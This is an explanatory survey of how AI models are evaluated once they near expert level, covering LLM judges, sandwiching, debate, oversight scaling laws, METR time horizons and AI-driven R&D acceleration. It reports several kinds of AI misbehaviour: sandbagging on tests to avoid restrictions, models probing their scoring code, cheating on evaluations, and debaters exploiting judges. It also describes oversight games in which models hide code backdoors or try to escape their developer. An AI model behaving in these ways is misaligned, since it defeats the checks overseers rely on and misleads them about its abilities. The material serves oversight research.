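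- Judging may be easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 4. This could help a great deal with tasks whose answers are easy to check, but in Krumdick and colleagues' tests, judges kept only a little of their grading ability on questions they had failed.
- The evaluator can divide the questions into groups, such as school subjects, and correct each group separately. A judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some groups. This rarely happened on MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in all 57 subjects. When Claude, the stronger model, judged GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in six.
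- The model under test may be weaker than the judge. Companies use many small models to save money, and a strong judge can make testing them much cheaper.

None of these methods is much help in measuring how well the strongest model performs on the tasks that are hardest to check.

The limit on weak model judges also applies to people. If crowd workers are less accurate than the model they grade, their verdicts can replace at most half of the expert labels.

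### Using what is known about the judge's mistakes

The factor-of-two limit assumes that the evaluator learns the judge's error rates only from the human labels. If the evaluator knew $\alpha$ and $\beta$ exactly, the limit would disappear. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, show that the variance would then be approximately

$$\frac{a(1-a)}{n + N\rho^2}$$

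Each judge grade would be worth $\rho^2$ of a human label. In the example with 90% accuracy and a $\rho^2$ of 4/9, 864 judge grades would give a margin of error of 3 points without any human labels.

Nobody knows the rates exactly, so Shen and colleagues restrict them to plausible ranges. They calculate these ranges from the human-labeled sample, so that each has a 75% probability of containing the true rate. They then choose the failure rate and the two error rates within these ranges that best explain all the grades. The ranges add no outside information, because they come from the same labels. The method reduces random error but introduces a small bias. The theorem does not rule out this gain in precision, because it covers only unbiased methods.

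In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with prediction-powered inference. When the researchers also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence, it was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative, about the same reduction as having 43% more labels would give. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But the judges in the main tests were about 10 to 16 times the size of the models they graded, so the results provide little evidence about grading a model stronger than the judge.

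Reusing error rates from an earlier project would save more labels but is risky. Suppose a judge rejects 90% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones. If a model fails 10% of the time, the judge rejects 18% of its answers. An evaluator who assumes from the earlier project that the judge rejects 12% of correct answers would calculate a failure rate of (0.18 − 0.12)/(0.90 − 0.12), or 7.7%. Collecting more judge grades would make the evaluator more confident in this figure without correcting it.

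### Testing whether a model is good enough

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below some maximum $t$. The worst mistake is then to approve a model that fails more often than that. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that limits the chance of this mistake, usually to 5%:

1. People grade a small sample of the model's answers. The judge grades the same sample, which gives estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
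2. The evaluator calculates how many answers the judge would reject if the model failed at exactly the maximum rate. This share is $\beta + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,t$.
3. The evaluator lowers that threshold to allow for chance, including the uncertainty in $\alpha$ and $\beta$.
4. The judge grades a large set of answers, and the model passes if the share of rejected answers is below the lowered threshold.

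Suppose the maximum failure rate is 25%, the judge has error rates of 10%, people grade 100 answers, and the judge grades 10,000. The threshold in step 2 is 30%, and step 3 lowers it to about 25%. A model with a true failure rate of about 19% would then have an even chance of passing. With the 100 human labels alone, that rate would be about 18%, so the judge's 10,000 grades hardly help. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would be 24%.

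Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and none of the practical methods they tried closed it. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually approved more of the models that should have passed than their own test did. Their test has the advantage of showing how good a judge must be to be worth using. The evaluator still needs human labels for each model and a separate labeled set for choosing the judge, because picking the judge that looks best on the same labels would raise the risk of approving a bad model. The 5% limit is also approximate and may not hold with very few labels.

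### Choosing which answers people grade

An evaluator can also try to reduce the number of human labels needed by carefully choosing which answers people grade. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a related task, estimating how closely a judge's scores correlate with human ones. The method draws 20 random subsets of the answers and calculates how well the judge's scores match those of other models in each subset and in the full set. People then grade the subset whose result is closest to the full set's. Across 15 datasets, the method needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy.

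The method saves human labels only if the other models' scores are a good guide to how typical a subset is, which may not hold when those models share the judge's mistakes. It also measures only the judge's reliability, so an evaluator who wants a model's success rate would still have to correct the judge's grades.

Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the evaluator decides how to choose the labeled items before seeing any results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings in which earlier human votes determine which models people compare next. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to calculate in advance how many labels a given precision requires. It advises keeping expert ratings as the standard for questions of values, such as those in safety and mental health evaluation.

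### Specialists who can only rule answers out

All these methods need people who can tell whether an answer is correct. There may be no such person for a question that spans several fields, but many specialists can still rule out wrong answers. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial knowledge to estimate a model's accuracy.

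One method applies to multiple-choice questions where each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the evaluator picks one specialist at random and asks them whether the option in their field is correct. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

Suppose there are four options. A model that answers correctly never picks the ruled-out option. A model that answers wrongly picks it a third of the time, because it is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options. So if a model picks the ruled-out option on 10% of the questions, it must be wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%. For $K$ options, if the model avoids the ruled-out option on a share $q$ of the questions, its estimated accuracy is

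$$\hat a = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

Ruling out one option reveals less than giving the correct answer, so the evaluator needs more questions to reach the same precision. Each ordinary label is worth $1 + (K-2)/a$ answers of "no", where $K$ is the number of options and $a$ is the model's accuracy. With four options and a model that is right 90% of the time, that is 3.2 answers, so the 384 labels in the earlier example become about 1,240. With 16 options and a model that is right only 20% of the time, the figure is 71. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply because the method uses no judge. The method doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed, but it allows people who couldn't supply an ordinary label to contribute.

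Yin and colleagues tested the method with simulated specialists, whose replies they generated from known answers. On questions from US medical licensing exams, GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the full dataset was 92.7%. Estimates from ruled-out options alone averaged 90.6%, and combining them with some ordinary labels gave 91.9%. The method did worse on a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries, where the estimate from ruled-out options alone had a standard deviation of about 16 points.

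Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies the effect of those mistakes. If 2% of the "no" answers wrongly rule out the correct option, a model that is 90% accurate appears about 85% accurate with four options and about 63% accurate with 16. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they suggest adapting existing statistical methods to handle this. Open-ended questions would first have to be converted to multiple choice, and the options must include the correct answer, which is hard to guarantee when nobody knows what it is.

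## Measuring models that outperform human experts

An automated grader can still score a model's answers to problems that no expert can check. Nobody can compare those scores with the truth, so any trust in them has to rest on other evidence, usually how well the grader did on easier problems.

### Carrying error rates over to harder tasks

The usual argument for trusting a grader has three steps:

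1. The evaluator runs the grader on a surrogate dataset, without showing it the known answers.
2. Comparing its verdicts with those answers gives the share of wrong answers it accepts, $\alpha$, and the share of correct ones it rejects, $\beta$.
3. The evaluator assumes that both rates stay the same on the harder tasks and uses them to interpret the scores there.

The first two steps are ordinary measurement, and a larger surrogate dataset makes them more precise but does not help with the third. Nie and colleagues tested their UQ validators this way, and the error rates apparently did not carry over.

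Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones on the surrogate dataset. On the harder tasks, a model is right 30% of the time, and the grader still accepts 90% of its correct answers. But its wrong answers are convincing enough that the grader accepts 40% of them. The model then scores 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 55%. Correcting this score with the error rates from the surrogate dataset gives (0.55 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 56%, nearly twice the model's true accuracy.

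There are several reasons to expect $\alpha$ to rise. Harder tasks allow mistakes that easier ones don't, such as misusing a theorem that no school problem requires. A surrogate dataset that doesn't contain these mistakes can't be used to measure how often a grader misses them. Wrong answers also become more plausible as models improve, because obvious mistakes tend to disappear first. On the hardest questions, the grader and the model may lack the same knowledge.

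Statistical guarantees don't remove the problem. When a method calibrates a grader on labeled data, its guarantees depend on how well those data represent actual use (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*).

An evaluator can at least look for warning signs by comparing the error rates on the easier and harder halves of the surrogate dataset. If $\alpha$ doubles from the easier half to the harder half, it will probably keep rising on harder questions. If it stays constant, that is encouraging, but it might still rise on questions harder than any with a known answer.

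### Sandwiching

Researchers can also test methods of supervision on tasks where experts still outperform the model. Non-experts supervise the model without the experts' help until they are confident in the results, and only then do the experts check them. This design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups. If a method's results repeatedly passed the experts' check on the first attempt, people would have some reason to rely on that method where no experts exist.

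Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version in 2022. Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions, which were from the MMLU exam or about short stories in the QuALITY dataset. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

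| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic, to ask for quotations they could look up, and to ask about each answer option in a new conversation to check for contradictions.

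They were much worse at judging whether their answers were correct. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of MMLU questions and 88% of QuALITY questions. Without an answer key, nobody would have detected these errors.

The experiment was also easier than the situation it was meant to imitate. Existing answer keys took the place of the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could tell whether their strategies were working. Bowman and colleagues also excluded two of the ten participants. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, which was better than the model, and the design requires supervisors who are less capable than the model.

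Help from a model doesn't always improve people's judgment. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have found that the benefits of working with a model depend heavily on the task. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which a model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing falsehoods.

Sandwiching also requires experts who are better than the model. As models improve, researchers have to look for tasks on which experts still outperform them, but evaluators have the least need for a substitute for experts on those tasks.

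### Debate

A non-expert who questions a single model may never hear the argument against its answer. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge may miss the flaw in a wrong answer, but the opposing model can point it out, and following an objection should be easier than thinking of one.

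Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and the judge asks questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments, which gave mixed results. Debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but without that advantage it didn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Hidden texts make the judge's task unusually easy because a quotation can settle a dispute about a story, whereas a quoted line from a proof is little help to a judge who can't follow the proof.

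In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, which used no hidden text, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and another argued for a false one. Each debate had three turns of at most 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = .028) but stayed roughly the same with consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

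The starting accuracy was low partly by design, since about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate clearly helped them, raising the number of correct answers from 38 to 53 out of 92, but 57.6% is not much better than a coin toss and has a margin of error of 10 points. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

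Results with language models as judges are more relevant to automated evaluation, but they were inconsistent. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain that drop (p = .068). Panels of several model judges didn't significantly improve on their members' initial answers. In panels of similar judges, a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong, even when the correct judge had been more confident. In diverse panels, judges in the minority switched more often when they were wrong.

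*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches the more favorable conclusion in its title, but in a different setting. The judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer, and a critic's argument, and its verdict serves as a training reward. Carro and colleagues also describe work in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

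Debate may produce a better grader, but the grader still needs validation. These experiments all measured the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers. Relying on that measurement for other questions again requires assuming that the judge's error rate is similar on those questions.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Instead of assuming that a grader's error rates stay constant, researchers can measure how they change as the supervised model gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer has rating $E_G$ and the opponent $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

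$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers gave each model separate ratings as overseer and as opponent, and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play it, then rise with general ability, and level off when the model plays perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game.

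They then tested four games that resemble oversight. In debate, the judge was the overseer, and its rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. In another game, one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code. Greater ability helped models more when writing backdoors than when looking for them. Stronger models' backdoors were more likely to work but no harder to spot. The other two games were Mafia, in which villagers try to identify a hidden killer, and a simulation in which an AI system tries to escape from the company that built it.

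Engels and colleagues also calculated whether it would help to use a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. The gap at each step is smaller, but the chain works only if every step succeeds. Suppose a task gives the overseer a 600-point advantage, enough to beat an equally capable opponent 97% of the time. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 76% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each of the two steps succeeds 91% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 83% of the time. Adding a second intermediate model would not improve this. If the task gives neither side an advantage, using the chain lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

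With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the escape game. All four rates fell further when the supervised model was stronger.

These are chances of winning a game, so an evaluator can't use them as error rates for a grader. They suggest that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the task as well as on the gap. Debate's advantage appeared on TruthfulQA, but on another set of questions neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much with ability. Extending any of these trends to models stronger than those in the study assumes that the trend stays linear, but the researchers' theory includes two points where the slope changes.

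### Time horizons

Evaluators mostly avoid grading answers that nobody can check. Instead, they look for longer tasks that a program can still score, and use people to gauge how difficult they are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes human experts, not how long the model works on it.

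METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for a task, $k$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t = h$, the chance of success is 50%.

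The table combines estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with one from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). All figures are in hours.

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

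The last interval is so wide because METR had few tasks that the model failed. Suppose a model completes 90% of 4-hour tasks and 80% of 16-hour tasks, and none of the tasks are longer than 16 hours. The curve would reach 50% at about 170 hours. If the model completed 75% of the 16-hour tasks, the curve would reach 50% at 64 hours, and if it completed 85%, at about 2,900 hours. METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a difference of five percentage points amounts to one or two tasks.

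The human times are also less certain for long tasks. METR had measured times for only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest, because paying several experts to spend days on a task is expensive. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all too high or all too low. Changing the tasks can affect the doubling time more. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from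 165 days to 131.

How long a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for models hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises steadily outside that range. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

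METR published a new version in November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and these times are again estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also includes tasks that require judgment. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of these evaluations useful.

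That last result is discouraging for anyone who hopes models will soon design their own tests. It also depends on the opinion of METR's staff, because no program can check whether an evaluation is useful. Even when a program can score the work, its scores can be too high. In an earlier study described by METR (2025), an agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed manual review.

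### Linking benchmarks on one scale

Another way to follow models past the limit of one test is to link it to harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. It treats the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $k_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates models. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores.

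For example, if two benchmarks have difficulties of 0 and 3 and $k_b$ is 1 for both, a model with a capability of 2 scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. A model at 4 scores 98% and 73%, and one at 6 scores 99.8% and 95%. Only the hard benchmark clearly distinguishes the last two models. Because the first model got a useful score on both benchmarks, its results determine the gap in difficulty between them, and a model tested only on the hard one can be placed on the same scale. Models from different years can therefore be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

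The index needs no new human labels, but every score in it comes from a benchmark's answer key or scoring program. Suppose a sixth of the hard benchmark's answers are wrong, as may be true of Humanity's Last Exam. A perfect model would score 83% and get a capability of 4.6, however far it was beyond the model at 4. Harder benchmarks with correct answer keys would solve this, if someone can write them.

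The index's units are also hard to interpret. A ten-point gain means that a model does better on tasks like those in the benchmarks, but not that it is more useful to a scientist by any particular amount. A developer that trains heavily on such tasks can raise its models' index without an equal gain on other tasks.

### Measuring the effect on AI research

Developers' own tests are also becoming too easy for their models. In one system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation, meaning that the model scored near the top of each. A top score can't rule out a dangerous ability or show how far that ability extends beyond the test. Anthropic therefore also asked its staff how much the models helped them.

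METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were not detailed enough, and earlier research had shown that people have trouble answering such questions accurately. In its own survey, METR (2026) distinguished speed from value. If a researcher uses a model to make a chart in ten minutes that would have taken five hours, the work went 30 times faster. But if the chart would not have justified five hours of work, the researcher gained much less than the speedup suggests.

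Evaluators can instead look at results. If models are speeding up AI research, a company that uses them should improve its models faster than it used to. METR tested this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

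METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration.

The main public figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so even this measurement of a real-world effect depends on benchmarks. Scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models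 may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The share due to AI is even harder to estimate, because nobody can observe Anthropic doing the same work without AI. METR had to judge from interviews and internal data what would have happened otherwise, and outsiders can't check much of that judgment. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was allowed to state its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. It also said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

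The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy counts acceleration the company observes or expects, provided AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it. Cotra also quotes a securities filing from early November 2026, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

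METR and Anthropic also disagreed about whether the earlier models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that they had, though it agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. Measuring effects is slow, so a company may learn that it has crossed a threshold only after building the next model.

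### Models that recognize tests

A low score is good evidence that a model can't do a task only if the model tried. Some models can evidently detect when they are being tested, including those METR found trying to work out how their scoring code worked. A model that detects a test might do badly on purpose, for example to avoid restrictions that a high score would bring.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails the test, and a model with it fails 5% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. Now suppose a model with the ability has a 30% chance of recognizing the test and failing on purpose. It would then fail 33.5% of the time, and after a failure the chance that the model has the ability would be 25%. Ten more failures would lower this only to 23%,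 because a model that recognizes the test once will probably recognize it again.

A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily hold back, so the right figure may be far below 30%. But an evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability needs some reason to believe the figure is low. A high score doesn't raise this doubt, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks, although it can cheat.

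When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it read the model's written reasoning, judged deliberate underperformance unlikely, and found many cases of cheating. METR also became more confident in the results after OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained and tested the model. Relying on written reasoning assumes that it is a reasonably complete account of how the model reached its answer, but Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that such reasoning can leave out factors that influenced an answer.

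Another check is to train the model briefly on good solutions and see whether its score jumps. Bowman and colleagues define capability as what a model can do after a small or moderate intervention such as extra training. A large jump suggests that the model already had most of the skill. But the method requires correct solutions to train on, which nobody may have for the hardest tasks.

### Cheaper checks or human judgment

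Researchers disagree about whether it will eventually be possible to measure models without people who understand the task. The case for using simpler checks instead is strongest where the structure of a problem guarantees that those checks will reveal errors. For example, a program can check a formal proof of any difficulty, and a similar guarantee is possible for some claims that people check themselves.

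Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which someone can accept a claim without understanding the argument for it. The person chooses small checks at random and accepts the claim once enough have passed. For example, a random test of whether two large tables of numbers have been multiplied correctly catches any wrong product at least half the time. Five independent tests let a wrong product through at most about 3% of the time, however capable the model that produced it. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the grader did on easier problems, so it avoids the weak step in the validation argument.

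Random checking works well only when an error makes many of the possible checks fail. If a single mistake in a schedule breaks one of its 1,000 requirements, a person who checks requirements at random would need about 3,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding it, which is more work than reading the whole schedule. If every false claim is sure to fail at least a tenth of the possible checks, 29 are enough. But people also make mistakes, and someone who wrongly fails 1% of the checks that should pass would reject a true claim about a quarter of the time over those 29 checks.

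Many important claims can't be split up like this. In an earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined result was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues' own simulations used models in place of people. For some pairs of models but not others, answers that the checking model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest.

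Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that automated evaluation has to start from expert judgment. Their company, Forum AI, builds such evaluations. They interviewed experts about how they assess AI-written answers about the news, turned their reasoning into written standards, and adjusted model judges until their verdicts matched expert labels. The adjusted judges did better than unadjusted models on every measure of how well they assessed an answer's sources. However, the comparison measured agreement with experts, so it favored judges adjusted to agree with them. It also doesn't show how to grade a model that is right when the experts are wrong.

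*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading developer uses debate or a similar method in its regular work. They propose that independent auditors select important pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody can explain a piece, work on it would stop. These audits would show whether people still understand the work well enough to judge it, but the auditors would need to understand it too.

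Expert judgment isn't always a reliable basis for evaluation either. Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that experts' intuition is reliable in fields with stable patterns and regular feedback, as medical diagnosis often has, but unreliable in areas such as long-range political prediction. If a model became better than the experts at such predictions, their opinion of its forecasts would be a poor measure of its ability, and evaluators would have to wait to see whether the forecasts came true.
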